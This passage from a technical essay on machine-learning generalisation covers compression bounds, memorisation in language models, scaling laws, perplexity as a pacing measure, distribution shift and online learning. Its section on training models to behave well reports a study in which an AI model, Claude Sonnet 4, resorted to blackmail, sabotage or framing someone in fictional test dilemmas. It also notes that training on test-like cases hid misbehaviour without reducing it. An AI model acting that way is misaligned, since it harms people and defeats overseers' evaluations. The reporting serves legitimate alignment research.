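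The prior-weighted bound still depends on a class of models, even though a file length belongs to a single model. The analyst chooses the code, and could give a ten-bit file to one of the arbitrarily reversed softness thresholds described earlier, which would then have the same margin as any other ten-bit rule. The margin is small for short files because there are few of them, fewer than 2^(L+1) of at most L bits. A model with a short description therefore belongs to a small class named in advance. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe Wilson's theorem as essentially structural risk minimisation with weights based on description length, and ask whether it is a form of regularisation. For the compressed CIFAR-10 network it plainly is, because keeping the network small meant failing to fit a third of its training labels.

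They also reply that the PAC-Bayes bounds are tight only if the models that fit the data happen to be compressible under the chosen prior. Lotfi and colleagues attribute this compressibility to the "tremendous amount of structure" in real datasets. The objection seems half right. Lotfi and colleagues measured the compressibility of CIFAR-10, so nobody has to assume it. The raw labels take up 20.3 kilobytes, while a network and the corrections to its predictions together take up 8.6. Once someone has found a short model that fits well, the guarantee holds under any data distribution. But the bound does not explain why labelled photographs have short descriptions in a code built around neural networks, or why training finds them.

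The choice of code hardly matters when the training set is very large, but it does matter for the standard image datasets. A program can translate one programming language into another, so the shortest descriptions in the two languages differ by at most the length of the translator. Wilson puts this length at a few kilobytes at most, which is negligible next to terabytes of training data. On CIFAR-10, however, a single extra kilobyte is enough to permit a gap of 24 points, more than the whole budget in the earlier example.

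According to Sterkenburg and colleagues, Mingard and colleagues (2025) use a Bayesian analysis to argue that deep networks have a built-in bias towards functions with short descriptions. The bias has to be strong, since the number of possible descriptions doubles with every added bit. If that argument is right, the analyst's choice of code is no longer arbitrary. It is still an open question why the functions that networks favour should be the ones that classify photographs correctly.

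Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several answers. One is that the world is simple, but they find this hard to believe in general, and the success of machine learning cannot both support the assumption and be explained by it. Another is that the way people collect and label data may produce simple patterns. A more modest approach is to study one domain at a time. Batterman and Woodward, for instance, argue that natural images have statistical regularities that deep networks are well suited to exploit.

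The evidence is mixed on how far the preference extends beyond images. Wilson cites work by Goldblum and colleagues showing that even convolutional networks, which were designed for images, have a provably useful bias on tables of data. Teney and colleagues found that the simplicity bias of standard networks is close to ideal for classifying images but poorly suited to tables. Both findings can be true, because a bound better than guessing shows only that a network has found some pattern, and another kind of model may find much more.

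## Does the picture fit large language models?

Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers trained repeatedly on the same 50,000 or so pictures. Large language models do most of their learning in *pretraining*, in which a network learns to predict each token in a huge collection of text from the tokens before it. The network processes most of that text about once and never gets close to fitting it perfectly.

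One reason is that text is not fully predictable. Suppose that in a collection of market reports, the words "this papaya is" are followed by "tasty" nine times in ten and by "bland" the rest of the time. No function of the preceding words can predict the next word correctly every time. A model does best by giving the two words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, for an average loss of 0.47 bits. A model that gave "tasty" a probability of 1 would have an infinite loss the first time "bland" came up. The lowest achievable average loss is the *entropy* of the text, which corresponds to the Bayes-optimal error in classification. A network can get below the entropy on its training text only by memorising.

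The other reason is the amount of training text. Chinchilla, the 2022 model behind the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. By contrast, the Inception network that memorised random labels had 33 parameters for each training image.

### Training loss as a test

In a single pass over the data, the training loss is an unbiased estimate of the true risk. Let w be the weights just before a step. They depend on the earlier batches but not on the next one, which is a fresh draw from the data distribution. The expected loss on that batch, measured before the update, is therefore the true risk R(w), just as it would be on a held-out set. A plot of these losses over the pass shows the true risk plus sampling noise, whatever the capacity of the model class.

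The argument requires documents to be independent draws from one distribution. If developers change the mixture of text during training, the loss tracks the risk under the current mixture. Duplicates are a bigger problem. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, from 2021, Lee and colleagues found one 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times in a standard web collection. In standard datasets, over 4 per cent of validation examples overlapped with the training set. Some repetition is deliberate. GPT-3's developers trained it on Wikipedia about 3.4 times over, but on less than half of their main web collection.

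With a negligible gap, the question of why a model generalises turns into the question of why its loss falls so quickly on fresh data. Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi proposed in 2020, in *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, that this might be the right question for image classifiers as well. They generated about 5 million images resembling CIFAR-10 and trained each network twice for the same number of steps, once on 50,000 images repeated 100 times and once on 5 million images seen once each. They then wrote

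test error with repeated data = test error with fresh data + the difference between the two.

The difference was often small until the first network had nearly fitted its training set. Convolutional networks beat fully connected ones on repeated images and also learned faster from fresh images.

This scheme can account for random labels. A network trained on them has a test error of 90 per cent whether the images are fresh or repeated, so the difference is zero even if the network trained on repeated images has memorised them all. But the scheme only replaces the original puzzle with the question of why convolutional networks learn quickly from fresh photographs. The evidence also came from synthetic images, and the difference is not guaranteed to be small when training continues long after a perfect fit.

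### How much can a language model memorise?

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris and colleagues (2025) ran the equivalent of the random-label experiment on language models. They trained small Transformers on sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carries 11 bits of information and each sequence carries 704. Since there is no pattern to learn, any loss below 11 bits per token on the training data must come from memorisation. Multiplying the difference between 11 bits and the loss per token by the number of training tokens gives the total bits memorised.

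As the number of sequences grew, this total rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with a million parameters could therefore store about 5,100 sequences in full. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the figure only from about 3.5 to 3.8, so most of the extra bits hold no memorised data.

To separate memorisation of real text from knowledge of the language, the researchers counted a passage as memorised only to the extent that the model predicted it better than a reference model that represented general knowledge of such text. Models with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters memorised more as the training set grew, until they reached their capacity. Beyond that point, memorisation of individual passages declined and the models generalised better. Double descent appeared at about the point where the information in the training set exceeded the model's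 capacity, which matches the account of the peak in image classifiers.

By these figures, ordinary pretraining is far from interpolation. At 20 tokens per parameter, a capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter comes to 0.18 bits per token. A model like Chinchilla has a loss of around 2.8 bits per token, so even if it used all its capacity for memorising, it could reduce its loss by only about 6 per cent. Many recent models train on far more text per parameter, so they have even less capacity per token. Morris and colleagues concluded that for an average passage, nobody could reliably tell from such a model's predictions whether the passage was in its training set.

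However, a model can have almost no generalisation gap on average and still reproduce a much-copied page exactly. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), Carlini and colleagues found that the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J had memorised at least 1 per cent of its training data. Larger models memorised more, and models were more likely to reproduce a passage word for word if it occurred more often in the data. Lee's team found that removing duplicates from training data made models produce memorised text about ten times less often.

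### When the text runs out

Computing power has grown faster than the supply of text, so developers may have to repeat their data. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff and colleagues measured the effect of this repetition with about 400 training runs. In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters trained on 44 billion tokens four times had a validation loss only 0.5 per cent higher than the same model trained on 178 billion different tokens.

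They fitted a formula in which each repetition is worth less than the one before. If a model makes r passes after the first over a fixed set of text, the total is worth about

1 + 15.4 · (1 − e^(−r/15.4))

sets of fresh text of the same size.

| Passes over the text | Equivalent sets of fresh text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 10.6 |
| 100 | 16.4 |

This formula is too optimistic because it allows extra passes to become useless but never harmful. Hernandez and colleagues had already shown in 2022 that uneven repetition can make a model much worse. They trained a model with 800 million parameters on a mixture in which nine tenths of the tokens were unique and the rest came from a tiny part of the data repeated 100 times. It performed only as well as a model half its size. They attributed this to the repeated part being small enough to memorise but large enough to use up much of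 the model's capacity.

The textbook U-curve also returns when data are scarce. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on only 200 million tokens, with no limit on computing time. With the usual settings, more passes over the data and more parameters eventually raised the validation loss. They then applied a classical remedy, tuning the regularisation, and found that the best weight decay was about 30 times the usual amount. With this tuning, the loss fell steadily as they enlarged the model to 1.4 billion parameters, or seven per token. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues had proved the same pattern for linear regression.

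Averaging the predictions of several independently trained models helped further. Kim's team extrapolated to unlimited model size and estimated that all their measures together would match the baseline with about a fifth of the data. Their training set of 200 million tokens is very small by current standards, but their fitted curves suggest that the advantage persists with more text.

Changing the training task can also delay overfitting. A *masked diffusion* language model learns to fill in randomly hidden tokens instead of always predicting the next one, so it has different tokens to predict on each pass over a document. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (Prabhudesai et al., 2025) reports that such models reach a lower validation loss than next-token models when text is scarce and computing power is plentiful. The random masks work much like data augmentation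 for images.

### Fine-tuning on small sets

After pretraining, developers often *fine-tune* a model on a much smaller set of examples, such as questions with good answers. At this stage the model is again heavily overparameterised, with billions of parameters trained on a few thousand examples over several passes. In *LIMA* (2023), Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 examples, or 65 million parameters per example.

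Measured by validation loss, these runs overfit quickly. When Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022, the validation loss began to rise after one pass over the fine-tuning data. They trained for 16 passes because people preferred the resulting answers. Zhou's team likewise found that validation loss was a poor guide to the quality of the answers, and chose among versions of the model by hand. The loss measures how much probability the model gives to one reference answer, though many other answers may be just as good. It also penalises overconfidence heavily, as it did with Soudry's image classifier.

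Having so many parameters does little harm to generalisation during fine-tuning, partly because the pretrained model is already close to a good solution. In 2020, Aghajanyan and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to recognise paraphrases by moving its weights in only 200 random directions, and it reached 90 per cent of the performance of full fine-tuning. For the same reason, Lotfi's compression bound was tighter when training started from a pretrained network.

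Fine-tuning is less benign when the examples contain facts that the model can't already supply. Gekhman and colleagues (2024) varied the share of such examples in a set of factual questions. The model learned these examples more slowly than the others, as image classifiers do with random labels. Once it had learned them, it gave more wrong answers to questions that it could answer correctly before fine-tuning. Stopping training early avoided most of the harm.

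### Scaling laws instead of bounds

The provable bounds for language models are far from tight, so they are little help in deciding how large a model to train. Engineers use *scaling laws* for that, which are curves fitted to the losses of many smaller models. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and fitted

L(N, T) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/T^0.28,

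where N is the number of parameters, T is the number of training tokens and the loss is in natural units (1 unit is 1.44 bits).

The three terms correspond roughly to Bottou and Bousquet's decomposition. The constant estimates the entropy of the text, and the second term is the approximation error of a model of limited size. The last combines the estimation and optimisation errors, since in a single pass fewer tokens also mean fewer steps. The formula explains why Chinchilla beat Gopher, an earlier model four times its size that had used a similar amount of computation:

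| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |

Unlike a bound, the formula predicts the actual loss, often to within a few hundredths, but it comes with no guarantee and is less certain far from the data it was fitted to. In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues refitted it to data reconstructed from the original charts. Their version gives Chinchilla a loss of 1.97, close to the 1.94 above, but puts the constant at 1.82 instead of 1.69. That leaves room for the loss to fall by about 0.15, compared with 0.25 under the original fit.

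Simon and colleagues compare scaling laws to Kepler's laws of planetary motion, as simple regularities that can precede a theory. With the exponents above, ten times the computation, divided optimally between parameters and tokens, reduces the loss in excess of the constant by about 30 per cent, so each further factor of ten reduces it by a smaller absolute amount. A scaling law describes a single combination of training method and data. If the loss starts falling faster while computation grows at its usual pace, somebody has changed the method, the data or both.

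### Does held-out loss measure capability?

In November 2026 a chart of this kind started a dispute. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that most AI methods only harness the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor of text. He therefore proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers compare their models by *perplexity*, the exponential of the average loss per token. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. He also suggested that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each limit only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

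The chart showed the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed held-out set of the company's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) of METR, which evaluates AI systems, fitted two straight lines to the figures. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

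People disagree about what caused the break. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, thinks the chart confirms that pretraining is still not plateauing. A LessWrong user, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks OpenAI was catching up. In gw's view, the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research at once and enlarged its models several times in quick succession with computing power it already had. If that is right, the steep line shows delayed progress, and extending it into the future would be a mistake. The chart has only a dozen or so points, all from one company, which is not enough to decide between these explanations.

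The measurement has weaknesses. Loss per token depends on how a model divides text into tokens. If two models predict a whole file equally well, but one splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 900, an average loss of 1.0 per token for the first corresponds to 1.11 for the second. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chart may not correct for a change in how text is split between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and OpenAI admits that the held-out set is small. Critics also pointed out that recent models train on more code, so a test on code may exaggerate their progress.

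Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, checked the last point on 19 models with downloadable weights. He measured their perplexity on web text, code and a miscellaneous mixture, all written after the models' training data ended, and corrected for differences in tokens. The three measures agreed closely, so the choice of code is less likely to distort the comparison, though OpenAI's models could differ.

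A more basic objection is that pretraining is only part of training. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was the lead author of the first well-known scaling laws for language models, in 2020. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) agrees that pretraining loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But the loss does not reflect the *reinforcement learning* that follows, in which a model learns from rewards to solve problems, write code and behave as an assistant. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) reports that GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. GPT-5.2, too, had hardly improved on the pretraining of GPT-4, released almost three years earlier.

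Ivanov used his 19 models to estimate how much progress the loss does not capture. He predicted each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, from its log-perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, the score still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open models overall. About half of the progress (52 per cent, with a margin of error from 35 to 75) would therefore have continued if perplexity had stayed the same. Ivanov doubts that the figure applies directly to the leading closed models, especially if developers responded to a limit on perplexity by putting more effort into everything else. Kaplan raises this possible shift as an objection to such limits, because reinforcement learning has alignment problems of its own.

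Held-out loss is still a reasonable estimate of the risk under one loss function and one distribution, but users and regulators care about different ones. A developer could even deliberately make a capable model score badly. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a model that gives zero probability to any text containing the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick at once. A company that switched from predicting the next token to predicting several at a time would be harder to judge, because it might have good reasons for the change and its figures would no longer be comparable with anyone else's. Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit on perplexity as one measure among several.

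## What happens when the distribution is not fixed?

A held-out score estimates a model's risk under the distribution that the test examples came from. Under a different distribution, a model with a perfect score may do no better than guessing. Suppose every soft papaya on the newcomer's island is brown and tasty, and every hard one is green and bland. The rules "tasty if soft" and "tasty if brown" then make the same predictions on the island. If the newcomer tests either rule on 10,000 new papayas from the island and finds no mistakes, its true risk there is very probably below 0.03 per cent.

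The newcomer then moves to an island where softness still determines taste, but half of the soft papayas are green and half of the hard ones are brown. The rule "tasty if soft" is still always right, but "tasty if brown" is now wrong half the time. Tasting more papayas on the first island, however many, would not have shown which rule would still work on the second.

Training still has to produce a particular set of weights. If the newcomer records each feature as +1 or −1, with +1 for soft and for brown, the minimum-norm solution gives both features a weight of 0.5. On a soft green papaya their contributions cancel and the output is zero. If the newcomer records colour as +2 or −2 instead, the weights become 0.4 for colour and 0.2 for softness. Colour contributes ±0.8 to the output and softness ±0.2, so the prediction matches colour whenever the two disagree. The choice of units therefore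 changes the model's predictions on the second island but not on the first.

*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) calls a feature *core* if its distribution given the label is the same in training and in use, and *spurious* if that distribution changes. Softness is therefore a core feature and colour a spurious one. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) deliberately creates a spurious correlation in 4,038 restaurant reviews, filtered so that those mentioning ambiance are always positive and the rest always negative. The model learns to predict that a review is positive whenever it mentions ambiance.

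Spurious features can do harm even when they are less reliable than the core ones. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, found that linear classifiers trained by gradient descent rely on spurious features even in easy tasks, and traced this to a geometric and a statistical skew in the data. To illustrate the statistical skew with the papayas, suppose softness always matches taste and colour matches it 90 per cent of the time, with both features recorded as +1 or −1. The maximum-margin classifier ignores colour, and gradient descent on the logistic loss approaches this classifier. But the influence of colour fades very slowly, because its weight settles at about 1.1 while the weight on softness grows only as the logarithm of training time.

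### Changed inputs and changed labels

The probability of a papaya and its taste is P(x)·P(y | x), and either factor can change. Under *covariate shift*, as in the move to the second island, the mix of inputs P(x) changes but the labelling rule P(y | x) stays the same. If the people there instead preferred firm papayas, P(y | x) would change, which some authors call *posterior drift*.

Weighting the training examples can correct for covariate shift. If 80 per cent of the training papayas are brown but only 20 per cent of those on the new island are, each brown papaya should count 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 times and each green one 0.8/0.2 = 4 times. Weighting makes estimates less precise, so 10,000 papayas weighted this way are only about as informative as 3,100 unweighted ones. It can't help with soft green papayas if the newcomer has never tasted one, and weighting the inputs doesn't correct for a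 change in the labelling rule.

Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, gives a bound with a separate term for each kind of change. If ERM trains only on the old distribution, its risk on the new one exceeds the lowest in the class by at most

(estimation term) + 2·(average change in the labelling rule) + 2·(total variation distance).

The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two input distributions assign to the same set of inputs. Papayas whose colour and softness disagree have probability 0 on the first island and 0.5 on the second, so the distance is 0.5. The last term alone is then 1, which makes the bound vacuous even though one of the two rules transfers perfectly.

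### Data that respond to the model

Sometimes the model itself changes the distribution, as when growers pick their fruit to suit the newcomer's choices. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues named this *performative prediction* in 2020 and judged each model by its risk on the distribution that results from its use.

Suppose the newcomer publishes a weekly forecast of the price of papayas. Growers who expect a high price hold back fruit, so the average price is 2 + 0.5 × the forecast. A forecast of 2 leads to a price of 3. If the newcomer updates the forecast to 3, the price becomes 3.5, and repeated updates bring it closer to 4, where forecast and price agree. If growers reacted three times as strongly, the price would be 2 + 1.5 × the forecast, and it would keep rising with each update without settling.

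Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges if the model's effect on the data is small enough relative to the curvature of the loss. It converges to a *stable* model, which is the best model for the data it produces. A different model might have a lower risk because it produces data that are easier to predict, but retraining would not find it.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a related problem in medicine. A network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the surgical ink that doctors had drawn around lesions they considered cancerous. The ink was good evidence in the training images, perhaps better than anything else in them, because the doctors knew things the images did not show. But if a clinic used the network to help make that judgement, doctors would not yet have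 marked the lesions.

An agent's actions determine what it observes next, so the distribution of its observations can change at every step. Suppose an agent learns by imitating an expert and chooses the right action 99 per cent of the time in situations the expert gets into. If its mistakes don't affect its later accuracy, it will make one mistake on average over 100 steps. But if the first mistake leads to unfamiliar situations in which every later action is wrong, the expected number of wrong actions is about 37. The error measured on held-out expert decisions would be 1 per cent in either case.

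### A bound for a new distribution

The best-known guarantee for a changed distribution comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Call the old distribution the *source*, S, and the new one the *target*, T. Every model h in a class H then satisfies

R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + ½·d(S, T) + λ.

The rate at which two models disagree can differ between source and target inputs. The divergence d(S, T) is twice the largest such difference over all pairs of models in the class. The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error, R_S + R_T, of any single model in the class.

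The proof takes three steps. Let h* be the best joint model.

1. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. So R_T(h) is at most R_T(h*) plus their rate of disagreement on the target.
2. That rate is at most their rate of disagreement on the source plus ½·d(S, T), by the definition of d.
3. On the source, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, which happens at a rate of at most R_S(h) + R_S(h*).

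Adding these up gives the bound, since R_S(h*) + R_T(h*) is λ.

This divergence is less demanding than total variation because it counts only differences that change how much some pair of models in the class disagree. It also requires no labels. Ben-David and colleagues show how to estimate such a divergence by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The better the classifier separates them, the larger the divergence.

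The difficulty lies in the last term. Suppose the class contains only two rules, "tasty if soft" and "tasty if brown". They always agree on the first island and disagree half the time on the second, so half the divergence is 0.5. Suppose also that the newcomer has seen the second island's papayas but not tasted them. The table shows three possibilities.

| What people on the new island find tasty | Target error of "soft" | Target error of "brown" | λ | Bound for either rule |
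|---|---|---|---|---|
| soft papayas | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| brown papayas | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| hard papayas | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The papayas look and feel the same in all three rows, so no amount of unlabelled data could distinguish the rows. Someone without target labels has to assume that λ is small, meaning that some model in the class works in both places. Someone who had those labels could estimate λ, but could also test the model directly without using the bound. Tasting a thousand papayas from the new island would measure a fixed rule's error there to within about 4 percentage points.

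Like the classical bounds, this bound becomes looser as the capacity of the model class grows. With 10,000 unlabelled examples from each distribution, the allowance for error in estimating the divergence is already 0.32 for straight lines across the papaya square. A network that can fit any labels can perfectly separate any two samples of distinct inputs. Half of the estimated divergence is then 1, which makes the bound vacuous even if the distributions are identical.

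A few labelled target examples are still useful for training. Ben-David and colleagues analyse a learner that minimises a weighted average of the source and target training errors, with weight α on the target. The averaged risk differs from the target risk by at most (1 − α)·(½·d(S, T) + λ). A larger α reduces this bound but relies more heavily on the small target sample, so the best α lies between 0 and 1 when target labels are scarce.

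### Equal test scores, different behaviour

The two papaya rules had the same source error, so the bound is the same for both, although only one transfers. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models with about the same held-out score. They distinguish this from cases like the surgical ink, where the best predictor on the training distribution has to use the spurious feature. When a procedure is underspecified, a model that transfers well may score as highly as one that does not, but nothing in the procedure favours it.

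One of their examples uses a standard epidemic model rather than a neural network. In the model, β is the rate at which an infected person infects others and D is the average length of an infection. Cases initially grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so early data determine only this difference. The growth rate is 0.1 per day both when β = 0.2 per day and D = 10 days and when β = 0.6 per day and D = 2 days. These two versions fit the early data equally well, but about 15 per cent of the population is ill at the peak in the first, compared with 1.5 per cent in the second. The version a fitting procedure returns depends on where its search starts.

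The researchers trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on 300 million images. They tested both networks on distorted ImageNet pictures and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

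| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Brightness changed | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| Contrast changed | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The scores of the ResNet-50 copies varied about 24 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and a copy's score on ordinary images gave little indication of its score on pixelated ones. The scores were much closer together on ObjectNet, but two copies still gave different answers for 51 per cent of its images, compared with 25 per cent of ordinary ImageNet images from the same classes.

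Similar differences appeared in other fields. Ten networks for detecting eye disease, identical except for the random starting point of fine-tuning, varied more in performance on images from a camera type missing from the training data than on images from types included in it. Different runs of the language model BERT were similarly accurate at judging whether sentences have similar meanings, but the correlation between their gender associations for professions and the actual share of women in those professions ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. The evidence was weaker for skin conditions, where accuracy on most skin types varied no more than chance would explain. The researchers describe that analysis as exploratory.

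### When accuracies lie on a line

Other evidence suggests that performance after a shift is far more predictable. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) evaluated more than 3,000 models on pairs of test sets, one from the training distribution and one from another. They converted each accuracy to a *probit* scale, which measures it in standard deviations of a bell curve. On this scale 50 per cent is 0, 84 per cent is 1 and 98 per cent is 2, so a gain of one percentage point counts for more near 100 per cent than near 50. When they plotted one converted accuracy against the other, the models often fell almost exactly on a straight line.

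For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on one of its rebuilt versions, the line relating accuracy on the original and changed distributions explained 99.7 per cent of the variation. For satellite photographs from later years, it explained 98.4 per cent. Nearest neighbours and other older methods followed the same lines as deep networks. More training data, longer training and different settings moved a model along the line but rarely off it. The bounds for changed distributions do not predict this regularity, because they only limit how far apart the two accuracies can be.

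This is compatible with what D'Amour's team found, because Miller and colleagues compared models whose accuracies differed by tens of points, whereas copies of one network differ by about a tenth of a point. A trend can be nearly perfect over the wide range and still not help in choosing between the copies. The trend also depends on the kind of shift. Foggy versions of CIFAR-10 images gave a clean line, but images with added random noise did not. The clearest exception was the task of finding tumours in tissue slides from a new hospital. Among models with 95 per cent accuracy on slides from the training hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50 per cent, no better than guessing, to 95 per cent.

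Researchers have since asked whether the lines result partly from how the tests are built. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) searches shifted test sets for subsets on which models with higher accuracy on the training distribution do worse. In a set of chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation between the two accuracies was 0.86 overall but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 images, about 77 per cent of the total. In a dataset of wildlife photographs, the correlation was 0.89 overall and −0.77 on a subset of 1,000.

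Since the search looked for negative correlations, finding some is less surprising than it sounds, but the researchers checked each subset on models that had played no part in choosing it. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and subsets of the hardest images had almost none, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the reversal. Some of the subsets also made medical sense, since models that were better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lining of the lungs. The subsets the search could find ranged in size from most of the X-rays to 6 per cent of a set of sketches. The preprint describes the positive correlation as "often" an artefact of pooling different examples, which the published abstract softens to "can be".

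*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, another paper by Salaudeen, argues that benchmarks with a clean line leave out the shifts in spurious features that they are supposed to test. If so, the line reflects the benchmarks researchers have chosen to build, and someone deploying a model in a new hospital cannot assume that the line holds there.

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy training labels, together with irrelevant "nuisance" features, can also be enough to make the correlation negative. The earlier example of benign overfitting suggests how. Its 100,000 junk features absorbed the label noise, and fitting that noise added only about 1 per cent of the noise variance to the error on new examples. This added error is proportional to the variance of the junk features in the new data. If that variance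 is a hundred times larger, the same model's added error rises to about 100 per cent of the noise variance.

### Training a model to behave well

The same problem arises when developers train language models to behave ethically. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, worked with tests that put Anthropic's model Claude in fictional dilemmas, where it could pursue its goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing somebody for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22 per cent of cases. They then trained it on different sets of examples:

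| Training examples | Size (million tokens) | Misbehaviour on the tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22 |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI behaves well | 30 | 15 |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | 30 | about 3 |
| A larger set of this kind | 85 | about 1 |
| Advice to *people* who face a dilemma | 3 | about 1 |

Training on dilemmas like those in the tests nearly eliminated misbehaviour on the tests, but it did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits of a broader range of situations. The model trained on advice did best on those audits, although its training examples looked much less like the tests. Kutasov and colleagues consider training on test-like dilemmas risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without doing much to reduce it. In learning theory terms, the tests had become a held-out set from the training distribution, so a low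 error on them was no longer evidence about other situations.

The content of the training answers clearly mattered a great deal, so the result does not show that examples work better simply because they differ from the test. The advice had gone through several rounds of revision, and when the researchers left out the last one, in which Claude rewrote the answers to fit its written principles, misbehaviour was 19 per cent. The audits cover a finite set of situations, and the researchers say they cannot rule out harmful behaviour in others. A bound like Ben-David's is of little use here because nobody can sample the situations that a model will face in the future.

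Alignment training can also be underspecified. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about how they were meant to behave, then gave both the same alignment training. The models could end up with different values. Examples of good behaviour may fit more than one rule, as may papayas whose colour and softness agree.

### Guarantees for any sequence

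Unlike bounds for two distributions, *online learning* does not assume that the data come from any distribution. In each of T rounds, the learner chooses a model, uses it to predict a label, and then sees the correct label. The sequence of examples can be arbitrary, and an opponent who knows the learner's method may even choose it. Since such an opponent can make accurate prediction impossible, theorists measure the learner's *regret*, which is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight.

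A standard method, *exponential weights*, keeps regret low for a class of N models. Each model starts with weight 1. In each round the learner picks a model at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and afterwards multiplies every model's weight by exp(−η × its loss), where η is a small constant and losses lie between 0 and 1. The bound follows from tracking the sum of the weights:

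1. The sum starts at N.
2. If the best model's total loss is L*, its final weight is exp(−ηL*), so the final sum is at least that.
3. In a round where the learner's expected loss is a, the sum shrinks by a factor of at most exp(−ηa + η²/8). This is the lemma behind Hoeffding's inequality. If the learner's total expected loss is L, the final sum is therefore at most N·exp(−ηL + η²T/8).
4. Combining steps 2 and 3 and taking logarithms gives L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

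With η = √(8·ln N/T), the right-hand side is √(T·ln N/2). For a million models and 10,000 rounds, the learner makes on average at most 263 more mistakes than the best model, or 2.6 per hundred rounds. The finite-class bound for the same numbers was 2.9 points. The regret bound per round is √(ln N/(2T)), which is the finite-class formula without the allowance for an unlucky sample. It needs no assumption about where the papayas come from.

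If the data are i.i.d., the online guarantee can be converted into a guarantee about true risk, which is called *online-to-batch conversion*. Each round's loss is then an unbiased estimate of the current model's true risk, as in a single pass of pretraining, so a model picked at random from the T rounds has an expected true risk at most 2.6 points above that of the best model in the class.

Without an assumed distribution, the learner needs the right answer after every round, and low regret so far guarantees nothing about the next round. Low regret is also of little use if every fixed model does badly. If tastes reverse every day, the best softness threshold may be wrong half the time, and a learner with zero regret would then be wrong just as often.

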